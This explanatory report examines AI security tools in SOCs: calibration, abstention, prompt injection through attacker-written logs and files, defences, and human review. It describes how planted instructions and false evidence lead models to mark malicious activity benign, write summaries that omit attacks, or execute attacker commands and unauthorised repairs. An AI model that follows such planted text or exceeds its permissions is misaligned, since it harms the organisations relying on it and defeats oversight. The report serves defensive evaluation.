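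Their calibration results are more worrying, though they cover only GPT-4o, the only one of the three models that exposed its output probabilities. For extraction, its ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the kind of item. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) reduced the ECE for CVE identifiers from 0.28 to 0.18 but raised it for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48. When the fine-tuned model had to recall which CVE identifiers a group had exploited, its ECE was 0.91 and its recall was zero. Because almost none of its answers were right, an ECE that high must reflect overconfidence.

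In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection of reports. The ECE of their stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. This does not show that calibration has become worse, because Qian asked the models for a confidence figure instead of reading their output probabilities, and scored their answers strictly. The answer key listed only the main facts of each attack, so naming a flaw that the report mentioned as background counted as an error. These cases made up about 66% of the errors, while only 1.2% of the errors had no support in the report.

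Qian also ran each extraction five times and counted how often the same item came back. For CVE identifiers, this agreement had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16–0.21, compared with 0.84–0.94 for stated confidence. Ranking CVE identifiers for review by agreement and by how often the report mentioned them raised precision in the top fifth to 17–19%, from 5–6% overall. Most identifiers in the top fifth were still wrong under the strict scoring, and 11 of the top 13 group names ranked by agreement were wrong.

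Agreement measures how consistently a model reads a text, not whether the text is true. When Qian added a false sentence that linked the attack to an invented flaw, the two Flash models accepted it in 96% and 100% of 45 cases. They repeated invented items about as consistently as real ones.

### A threshold with nothing to act on

In one of Canale's triage designs, a model could close an alert only if it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. His fine-tuned models gave exactly 0.9 with every answer because all their training examples contained that figure, so the threshold never stopped a "benign" verdict. One of these models left 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict without any alert. Another, which was trained for longer and gave the same confidence, left none without an alert.

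Canale recommends leaving confidence figures out of the training examples and calculating confidence separately, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, adjusted using other alerts. He did not test this. The two Gemini models' stated confidence had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, where lower is better. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

Warning a model that mistakes have serious consequences may not help either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on general test questions. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is correct. But the models abstained less often than their stated confidence warranted. A program that abstained whenever that confidence fell below a threshold would have scored better than the models did.

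### Asking the same question again

When Canale reran the two Gemini models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated its verdict on all 169 alerts, while Gemini 4 changed some of its verdicts. Flash-Lite was still worse at triage, missing more attacks than Gemini 4.

Both models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most likely next token each time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives three likely reasons why the output of cloud services can still vary at this setting, none of which customers can see. Rounding differs with the number of requests a chip processes together, some models route text through different internal parts depending on other customers' requests, and providers spread work over different hardware.

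How much the output varies depends on the task. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a model classified 200 add-ons for AI agents by security risk. Eleven classifications changed on a second run, and 18 changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. Seven add-ons were in both groups, which suggests that the changes were concentrated in the borderline cases that a SOC would most want a person to review.

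Open-ended searches vary far more. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same bug search ten times on the same code. Each run reported 125 to 147 findings. Together they covered 243 locations, but only 56 of these appeared in every run. Among findings the model flagged several times within one run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those flagged once.

Repeatability is a poor basis for choosing a product. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran each model three times. Gemini's results varied least between runs, but Claude had a 15% higher detection rate.

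### A planner that abstains

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, a study from February, made disagreement between predictions the trigger for abstention. Their system plans the recovery from an attack one action at a time:

1. The model reads the logs, a description of the network and the actions taken so far, and proposes *N* possible next actions. The experiments used *N* = 3.
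2. For each proposed action *i*, the model predicts *T*ᵢ, the time still needed to finish the recovery after that action. The study measures this time as a number of actions.
3. A program calculates a consistency score, λ = exp[−(β/*N*) × Σ(*T*ᵢ − *m*)²]. Here *m* is the average prediction, Σ adds up the squared differences over all *N* actions, and β, set to 0.9, controls how quickly the score falls as the predictions diverge. Identical predictions score 1, and widely scattered ones score close to 0.
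4. If λ is no higher than a threshold γ, the system abstains. Otherwise it chooses the action with the shortest predicted time remaining.
5. After abstaining, the system gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from an expert or from a test on a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network). It adds the feedback to the prompt and returns to step 1.

The experiments used a strict threshold of γ = 0.9. Hammar and colleagues give predictions of 10, 12 and 11 as an example of similar estimates, but these score 0.55. Even 10, 10 and 11 score 0.82, so if the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are the same. The score also compares predicted outcomes rather than actions, so three useless actions can pass if the model misjudges them in the same way.

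The researchers tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. They report recovery up to 30% faster than with frontier models of the time, measured by the number of actions rather than elapsed time. This measure leaves out the time spent on feedback. The planner needed 12.02 actions on average, 26% fewer than the 16.21 needed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models. Without the predictions and the feedback, the small model needed 21 actions, more than Gemini, so the comparison mainly shows how much these additions helped.

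### What the bound covers

In this study, an action is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining. The definition therefore covers not only invented content but also actions such as shutting down a real but unrelated server.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected *n* = 100 calibration sets. Each was a set of proposals from which the system, if it could not abstain, would have chosen a hallucinated action, as a manual check had confirmed. They write κ for the highest acceptable risk, here 0.05. The threshold is the lowest γ for which at least (*n* + 1)(1 − κ) of the calibration sets, rounded up to a whole number, score γ or less. In this case that means 96 of the 100. For a new set of proposals *A*, the bound is

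P(π(*A*) ≠ ∅) ≤ κ

where P is probability, π is the decision rule in step 4 and ∅ stands for abstaining. The proof is short. The new set's score is equally likely to take any of 101 positions among the 100 old scores, so the chance that it lands above the 96th is 5 in 101, just under 5%.

The proof assumes that the calibration sets are independent and that the new set comes from the same distribution. Every calibration set led to a hallucinated action, so the bound applies only to new sets that would also lead to one. Under these assumptions, the system acts on at most 5% of hallucinated choices, but hallucinations could still make up more than 5% of the actions it takes.

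The difference can be large. Suppose the model makes 1,000 choices, of which 100 are hallucinated, and the system acts on 5% of those and 60% of the sound ones. It then takes 545 actions, and fewer than 1% are hallucinated. Now suppose that in unfamiliar incidents 600 of the 1,000 choices are hallucinated, and the system still acts on 5% of those but only 30% of the sound ones. The bound still holds, but the system takes 150 actions, and 30 of them, or 20%, are hallucinated.

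*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the overall chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) limits the error rate among released answers directly. It estimates this rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. For a SOC that carries out a tool's recommendations, a guarantee on this rate is usually more useful than one on the overall chance of releasing a wrong answer.

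The planner's bound also covers only one round of proposals, but the system tries again after abstaining. If the model kept choosing hallucinated actions and each round had an independent 5% chance of letting one through, the chance of at least one getting through in ten rounds would be about 40%. Feedback should improve the later proposals, but it also makes them less like the calibration sets. A second theorem shows that the loop eventually reaches a consistent set of proposals. It assumes that the probability of the model choosing an action exactly equals the probability, given the evidence, that the action is the best one. It also assumes that feedback is an unbiased numerical score. A real language model may not choose actions this way, and the experiments used written text as feedback.

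### When the kind of incident changes

The bound holds for a new kind of incident only if the new consistency scores follow the old pattern. A threshold set on ransomware cases, for example, carries no guarantee for the theft of cloud passwords. A new attack is dangerous if the model misjudges it consistently, because its predictions then agree and the system acts on them. Hammar and colleagues did not test a threshold set on one kind of incident on another kind.

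*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a guarantee that a model's list of candidate answers would include the right one 90% of the time. When the model first saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer, the list included the right one only 74% of the time, although the questions had not changed. The same could happen in security products where several agents read each other's conclusions.

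The closest evidence on new attacks comes from small neural networks for intrusion detection rather than language models. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) found that one such model's calibration error rose from about 0.04 on familiar network traffic to 0.40 on traffic from later days. Santillana also left whole families of attacks out of the training data and had the model abstain whenever its confidence was below 50%. On the UNSW-NB15 dataset, it abstained on between 3% and 92% of the unfamiliar attacks, depending on the family. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, it almost never abstained and classified about 94% of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. Raising the threshold to 99% increased abstention on CIC-IDS2017 to only 18%, because the model's confidence in its wrong answers was close to 100%.

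Repairs exist, but they need information about the new cases. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new questions, but its improved results come from a general-knowledge test, not from security incidents. Santillana retrained his network with labelled examples of the new attacks. Abstention rose from 38% to 88% on UNSW-NB15. On CIC-IDS2017 it stayed at zero, though detection improved. Someone has to recognise new attacks before they can be labelled. Thresholds can also become outdated without new attacks. Qian found that rankings by agreement still worked on newer reports, but that fixed thresholds had to be reset.

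### The cost in analyst time

The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those were unnecessary. Abstention reduced the share of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. If the averages are per incident, abstention prevented about half a hallucinated action in a 12-action plan, or one for nearly every five requests. The planner used about four fewer actions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an analyst had to supply the feedback, the time saved would disappear once each reply took about twice as long as a typical recovery action. A digital twin could supply the feedback instead, but someone would have to build and update it.

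In triage, an alert the tool abstains on takes as much analyst time as one it escalates. At 3,000 alerts a day and 75 minutes per investigation, a tool that abstained on 10% of alerts would create 375 hours of work a day, enough for about 47 analysts. At 1%, it would still occupy nearly five. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" on every harmless case, which shows how abstention can keep a tool safe while making it useless. Sending doubtful alerts to another automatic search first would take less analyst time, if the search adds new evidence.

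Canale's results give a rough estimate of the extra work needed to catch more attacks with a threshold. Requiring 0.9 confidence, along with a limit on the alert's risk score, caught six of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite would otherwise have missed in a day and a half. It also added 4.6 false alarms a day, or almost six hours of investigation. That is little extra work for the number of attacks caught in his heavily attacked simulated company, but a real company would spend similar hours to catch far fewer.

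Some tasks can tolerate a looser threshold for accepting a model's answers. In *When to Trust the Map*, Heo, Park and colleagues (2026) used a model to link vulnerabilities in cars to attackers' techniques, and a calibrated score to decide whether to accept each link, send it for review or hold it back. The automatically accepted links were correct 87.8% of the time. An error rate of about one in eight may be acceptable for sorting a backlog that analysts will revisit, but not for closing alerts that nobody will check again.

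Santillana bases the threshold on the relative costs of abstaining and of giving a wrong verdict. If abstaining costs a fraction *c* of what a wrong verdict costs, the tool should abstain whenever its confidence is below 1 − *c*. The threshold is therefore 50% when abstaining costs half as much as an error, and 99.9% when it costs a thousandth as much. A model's stated confidence is too coarse for a 99.9% threshold, because models tend to round to the nearest 5%, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which also found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. To use that threshold, a SOC would need a score calculated outside the model's text and enough of its own labelled alerts to measure an error rate as low as one in a thousand.

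## Prompt injection through the evidence the tool reads

An error rate measured on past alerts may no longer hold once attackers start using prompt injection, which means writing text to manipulate the model that reads it. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the model writes text that the model later processes. Indirect injection is the serious worry for an AI security tool, because the tool's job is to read what attackers leave behind. Direct injection is a minor one, because the tool's users are mostly the organisation's own analysts.

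### Why security tools are unusually exposed

A SOC tool reads text written by attackers as part of its normal work, whereas an assistant that summarises web pages encounters hostile text only if its user opens the wrong page. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that servers record attackers' requests by design, so anyone who can reach a server can put text in front of the model. Emails and suspicious files carry the same risk, since the attacker may have written every word of them. A firewall that correctly refuses a request usually still logs it, so blocking the attack doesn't remove the text.

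The other cause is that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log entries as one sequence of tokens. An ordinary program treats a log field as data because its code never does anything else with it. Only training enables a model to separate instructions it should follow from text it should only analyze, and training makes the right response likely but not certain.

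The harm depends on what the tool does. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's presentation at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, tools that can no longer reach any conclusion, and tool calls that the attacker directs. Only the first is a missed attack in the usual sense. Decoys and stalled tools take up analysts' time, which could help hide an intrusion elsewhere, and a test that measures only the missed-attack rate would not detect them.

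### Public cases

Public reports of real attempts are rare. The clearest example is Skynet, a malicious program that Check Point Research documented in 2025. It contained text addressed to AI scanners. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attempt failed because the scanner detected the text and did not follow it.

Known cases of prompt injection are probably weighted towards failed attempts. When an attempt succeeds, the tool marks the file harmless and nobody is likely to open it again, whereas a researcher can find the odd text left by a failed attempt. The small number of reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attempts are rare.

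*GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, a page from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes demonstrations at DEF CON in August 2026 in which security alerts led AI investigators towards unauthorised repair actions. All the reported attacks were controlled tests.

### False evidence that contains no instruction

An attacker may plant instructions or false statements in the logs a model reads. The model loses no useful evidence by ignoring every instruction, because genuine log entries never contain instructions about what the software reading them should conclude. It can't ignore every factual statement, though, because it needs the information logs record about people, programs and purposes, most of which is true.

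Plausible false evidence has misled models more often than planted instructions have. Choi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 35 malicious programs that it had already identified correctly. Planted instructions changed none of its verdicts, but a plausible false account of the program changed 30 to "benign". Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were more resistant, though they often rated the programs as less severe or gave their verdicts with less confidence. In Canale's simulated company, fixed instructions in the logs made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite close one extra case and Gemini 4 none, whereas plausible false evidence worked much more often on both. These results fit Liu and Gao's on scanners' false assurances and Qian's on false sentences in threat reports.

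Forged evidence fools people too, and intruders disguised their activity long before language models existed. Analysts have long dealt with this by checking claims against records that an outsider can't edit. For example, if a log entry suggests that someone approved an unusual action, an analyst can check the organisation's own register of approved changes. Choi and colleagues argue that AI tools likewise need to separate verified facts from claims the attacker controls. In their test, telling the model to verify claims helped only partly, and it still classified 42.9% of the malicious programs as benign.

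Many definitions of prompt injection cover only text that the model treats as an instruction. A vendor using such a definition in its tests could truthfully report an attack success rate of zero for a product that still treats most false evidence as true.

### Attacks on a log analyst

Pandey and Bhujang provide the fullest breakdown by task and defence. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst. A program generated log entries in the style of two public datasets, and the researchers planted hostile text in the malicious ones. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

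The experiment combined four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks into 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. In the labelling task, an attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. In the recommendation task, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalation. In the summary task, a summary counted as compromised if it followed the planted text, left out the attack or ended in a false all-clear.

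With no defence, the log fields went into the prompt as plain text after a short description of the model's role. The first defence put markers around each field and added a note to the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that blanked out phrases typical of injection. The third kept the markers, dropped the filter and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

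The table shows the average success rate over the four kinds of text, with the rate for the most successful kind in brackets:

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% (68%) | 38% (96%) | 21% (39%) | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 8% (17%) | 31% (75%) | 13% (37%) | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and filter | 11% (22%) | 19% (35%) | 9% (21%) | 13.2% |
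| Marked fields and fixed output | 12% (33%) | 16% (38%) | 8% (20%) | 11.8% |

The bracketed figures are a better guide to the risk than the headline fall in the average from 26.6% to 11.8%. The averages include kinds of text that never worked on some tasks, and an attacker has no reason to keep using those. With the most successful text, at least one attack in six still succeeded on every task, whichever defence was used.

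A SOC that chose its defence by the overall average could make its triage worse, because the defence with the best average was not the best for triage. For labels, marked fields alone let through 17% of the most successful attacks, compared with 33% when the output was fixed as well. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the gap between 17% and 33% is probably not chance, although the gap between 17% and 22% could be.

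Summarisation was the most vulnerable task under every defence. A summary requires many small decisions about what to mention and how strongly to put it, and planted text can sway any of them, whereas a label is a single decision. In the worst condition, 96% of the summaries were compromised. None of these explicitly called the activity benign, but they omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched for false "benign" labels would have missed them all, and a colleague who took over the incident with only the summary might have missed the problem too.

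The study covers one small, old model and artificial logs, and the model could not search for more evidence or take any action. The entries also seem to have been easy to label. Two of the four kinds of planted text never changed a label, which suggests that the model would have recognised nearly all of these attacks without the planted text. Planted text might have more effect on ambiguous entries, where a model is already unsure. A scripted stand-in for the model, based on earlier research, predicted the results poorly, so these rates may be an equally poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would behave.

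### Why none of the defences closed the gap

Marking the fields helps the model identify untrusted text, but the markers and the warning are just more tokens in the prompt. The model still has to process the hostile text to assess it.

A filter removes only phrases that its author expected. An attacker can word the same request in many other ways, and false evidence may contain no suspicious phrase. A filter can also delete evidence the analyst needs, since the planted text is itself a sign of an attack.

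Restricting the model to fixed outputs stops it from repeating an attacker's words to the analyst, which is useful if those words include a misleading link or command. But the restriction takes effect after the model has read the evidence, so the attacker's text can still lead it to pick "benign" from a list of three labels.

These defences fail in different ways, so combining them should help. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, using three models in commercial use. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 carry hostile text meant to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filtering, a stricter prompt and checks on the output cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks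 still succeeded. That may be acceptable for a tool whose summaries an analyst checks against the log, but it is hard to accept for one that closes alerts without anyone seeing them.

The starting rate of 83.4% is about three times the rate Pandey and Bhujang reported. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports that attacks succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) of a simulated log summariser, across five open models and nine conditions. The studies used different hostile text and counted different outcomes as success, so their averages can't show which kind of tool is safer.

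*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and carry out repairs. Each model received the same 32 hostile log texts five times. When the models had permission to act, the share of runs in which they executed the attacker's command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. An instruction not to carry out repairs brought most of the models down to 0%, but Llama still executed the command in 30% of runs. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of the prompt. Withholding permission to carry out repairs also works better than an instruction against them, because the model may disregard the instruction.

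### What repeated attempts add

Most of these tests gave the attacker one try. Canale also tested an automated attacker that could see the model's verdict and try again. He compared each model alone with the same model behind a policy gate, a set of fixed rules outside the model. The rules were the same limits on stated confidence and risk score that had caught some of the attacks Flash-Lite missed.

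| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases closed without any planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the other cases closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share closed after repeated attempts | 56% within eight | 17% within four |
| Share closed after repeated attempts, with the policy gate | 30% | 8% |

Flash-Lite wrongly closed more cases through its own bad judgement (19) than through manipulation (about 15). Gemini 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. Further attempts against it gained the attacker nothing, though the attacker had only half as many as against Flash-Lite. The gate roughly halved the attacker's success against each model, but for Gemini 4 that is a difference of about two cases, too few to measure the benefit precisely.

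Canale's final design did better still. With four rounds of feedback, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks whose detection depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and the design missed none of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but those attacks were still caught because each had set off another alert that the planted text could not reach.

So the protection came from having several independent traces of the same attack, and a company with fewer log sources would have less protection. The test also had only seven cases, and even a true loss rate of one in three would produce no losses in seven cases about 6% of the time. The attacker was a small model on a limited budget, and a skilled person might have done better. But a real outsider seldom sees a SOC's verdicts, so retrying would be harder than in this test.

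### Whether anyone can fix it completely

The NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed comes from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues against the comparison with SQL injection, which many security professionals find natural. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text, whatever it contains.

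David C's central claim is that a language model cannot separate instructions from data because it takes in everything as one sequence. Methods that mark the data or train the model to prioritize its developer's instructions therefore try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, a set of personal research notes, also states that training a model to rank instructions by their source provides no formal guarantee.

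David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so the NCSC advises limiting the risk rather than hoping to remove it. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He also advises caution about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and about filters that block known bad phrases.

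He also passes on a design rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, a SOC tool that reads the logs of a public web server could not close alerts while doing so, because the logs contain text from anonymous visitors, who would not be allowed to close them.

The NCSC's argument correctly explains why nobody can prove that a current model will ignore planted text, as they can for a database that uses parameterised queries. It doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, and a defence with no guarantee can still fail very rarely. Karanjai and colleagues reached much the same view as the NCSC from their tests, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The main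 challenge to the NCSC's pessimism comes from the falling attack success rates that developers report.

### Developers' own figures

Anthropic has published results for several Claude models, some from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 in a VentureBeat article, and those for the two later models in The Decoder's article on Opus 5.

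| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
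| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

On the same Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

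The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in one environment and failed against most attacks in another, so a vendor that quotes a single rate for its underlying model reveals little about how well its own product resists attack. The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some test cases resist almost any number of attempts while others fail early, so repetition helps an attacker find the weak ones.

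Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true success rate could still be about 2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many people attack the tool. If 1,000 attackers each made 15 attempts against a tool with Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test, about 20 would succeed.

None of the tests in the table was set in a SOC. They cover agents that write code, browse or operate a computer, and the attacker usually tries to make the agent do something it shouldn't. A triage tool can fail just by treating a false entry as true and returning an ordinary verdict. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 became more resistant to direct prompt injection, which matters less to a SOC. Shah's 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 did involve logs, but it counted executed commands, not mistaken conclusions. Recent models seem to have become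 much better at ignoring instructions in their evidence, but there is far less evidence that they have become equally good at recognizing false statements.

### Designs that separate planning from reading

David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep hostile text away from it. He cites CaMeL, one of the first major designs of this kind, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. According to the wal.sh notes, one model writes the plan, and an ordinary program carries it out and enforces limits on how each piece of data may be used. A log entry might then fill in a value, such as the address to look up, without being able to add a step to the plan.

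Like other checks outside the model, this separation protects actions better than verdicts. If its rules forbid sending data to outside addresses, an investigating agent built this way could read any amount of hostile text without doing so. But its verdict on an alert has to depend on the log entries, so text an attacker wrote in them can influence it. To protect verdicts, a SOC has to rely on evidence the attacker could not write, such as records from a second system, and on fixed rules about which alerts the model may close.

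## Human review and limits on automatic action

Many SOCs have a person review an AI security tool's decisions before they take effect, on the theory that an unreliable tool does little harm if someone catches its mistakes in time. This works only if the reviewer sees the case, has time for it, can check the evidence and disagrees when the tool is wrong. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice unchecked, makes that disagreement less likely. The protection provided by legally required human oversight depends on the same conditions.

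All four conditions must hold for the same case. Suppose a tool wrongly dismisses 10% of attack alerts, analysts look at half of its dismissals, and they recognise 54% of the mistakes they see. They then correct 27% of all the mistakes, and the team still misses 7.3% of the attacks.

### Seeing the case and having time for it

If analysts see only the alerts a tool escalates, they can correct its false alarms but can't catch the attacks it missed. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent works this way. It checks emails that employees have reported as suspicious and closes those it classifies as harmless so that analysts don't spend time on them (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

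A SOC that shows analysts every verdict needs enough analyst time to review them. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou measured triage times in a university SOC where two researchers worked as entry-level analysts. The researchers handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an agent that gathered the evidence and drafted a report, alternating which came first. The paper reports a time saving of about 40%, but the individual times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 minutes with the agent, which is 36% less.

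The order made a large difference, because anyone handling a ticket for the second time already knows the evidence. The agent appeared to cut handling time by 56% when it was used second, but by only 4% when it was used first. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, but each average covers only four tickets, and the two sets are different. One ticket took longer with the agent. The agent probably does save time, but eight tickets are too few to show how much.

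Even at the assisted average of 8.5 minutes, 3,000 alerts a day would need 425 hours of work, or about 53 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A SOC with ten analysts could spend only 1.6 minutes on each alert. In that time, an analyst can read a verdict and click "approve", but can hardly check the evidence behind it.

### Microsoft's trial

Bono's trial is the best evidence on whether analysts disagree with a tool when it is wrong. But Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and its brochure *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* cites randomised trials as proof of its agents' value.

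The trial had 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless, using screenshots, attachments and lists of links. The analysts were randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 52 worked without the agent, and a group of 56 saw its verdicts and short explanations. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but didn't know an agent was involved. Part of the analysts' pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

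Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono also reports a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, meaning the F1 score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93.

Both figures depend on the assumption that analysts see only the emails the agent flags. They also come from a sample of 93 emails, 11 of them malicious, on which the agent made no mistakes. Under those conditions, no harmless email reached the analysts with the agent, so they couldn't raise a false alarm. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

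On larger samples, Microsoft measured precision and recall of about 80%. With an agent of that accuracy, analysts would find 5.0 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the F1 score would rise by 48%. If a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts would find 3.1 times as many per minute. These are large gains for a team with a long queue, but the share of malicious emails caught would not change significantly.

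To find out how analysts respond to errors, Bono gave each person one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Both came with plausible explanations. The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email wrongly when they reviewed the whole queue:

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
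|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts are statistically significant. A false "harmless" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the malicious email from 17% (about 9 of 52) to 46% (26 of 56). The Russian-language article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, October 2026) reports that analysts who were told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those without a hint. This claim probably comes from the same trial, where the ratio was 2.7.

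Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. Analysts using the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than unaided analysts did, and they accepted a false "malicious" verdict only slightly more often than unaided analysts made the same mistake. But each person saw only one email that the agent had wrongly called malicious, so the trial could easily have missed a true increase of 20 percentage points. Accepting a false alarm is also the less dangerous error, since it wastes time but doesn't let an attacker in.

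Agreeing with the agent also helped analysts avoid false alarms. Unaided analysts wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw a correct "harmless" verdict made this mistake 14% of the time. An analyst who rejected all of the agent's advice would lose this improvement.

Bono argues that analysts' agreement with "harmless" verdicts is a reason not to show them those emails. This saves time, but the trial supports it less strongly than he suggests. When malicious emails were wrongly judged harmless, analysts who saw the verdict still caught 54% of them, while automatic closure would have caught none. Unaided analysts caught 83%, so much of the problem seems to come from showing the verdict before the analyst has decided.

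Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall would label 882 of them harmless, including about 24 malicious ones. If analysts reviewed those 882 with the agent's verdict on screen, they would catch about 13 of the 24 and raise 120 false alarms. Without the verdict, they would catch about 20 and raise 300. Whether the seven extra catches justify 180 extra false alarms depends on what a successful phishing email costs the organisation. The real number of catches may also be lower, because Bono attached the false verdicts to emails that the agent had classified correctly, and emails that actually fool the agent may fool people more often.

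### Editing a model's summary

Google's analysts were better at correcting a model's text when they had the full incident record and were tasked with fixing the text. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised 50 closed incidents at Google, including malware infections, phishing and exposed passwords. Eighteen of the company's analysts took part in the 2024 study, twelve of them with more than ten years' experience.

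Fifteen of the analysts compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written when the incidents happened. They preferred the colleague's version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They noted missing details in 35% of the comparisons and factual errors by the model in 42%, but factual problems in a colleague's summary in only 4%. One analyst said a summary implied that the security software had blocked malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. A manager who relied on that summary might have decided that the machine needed no further work.

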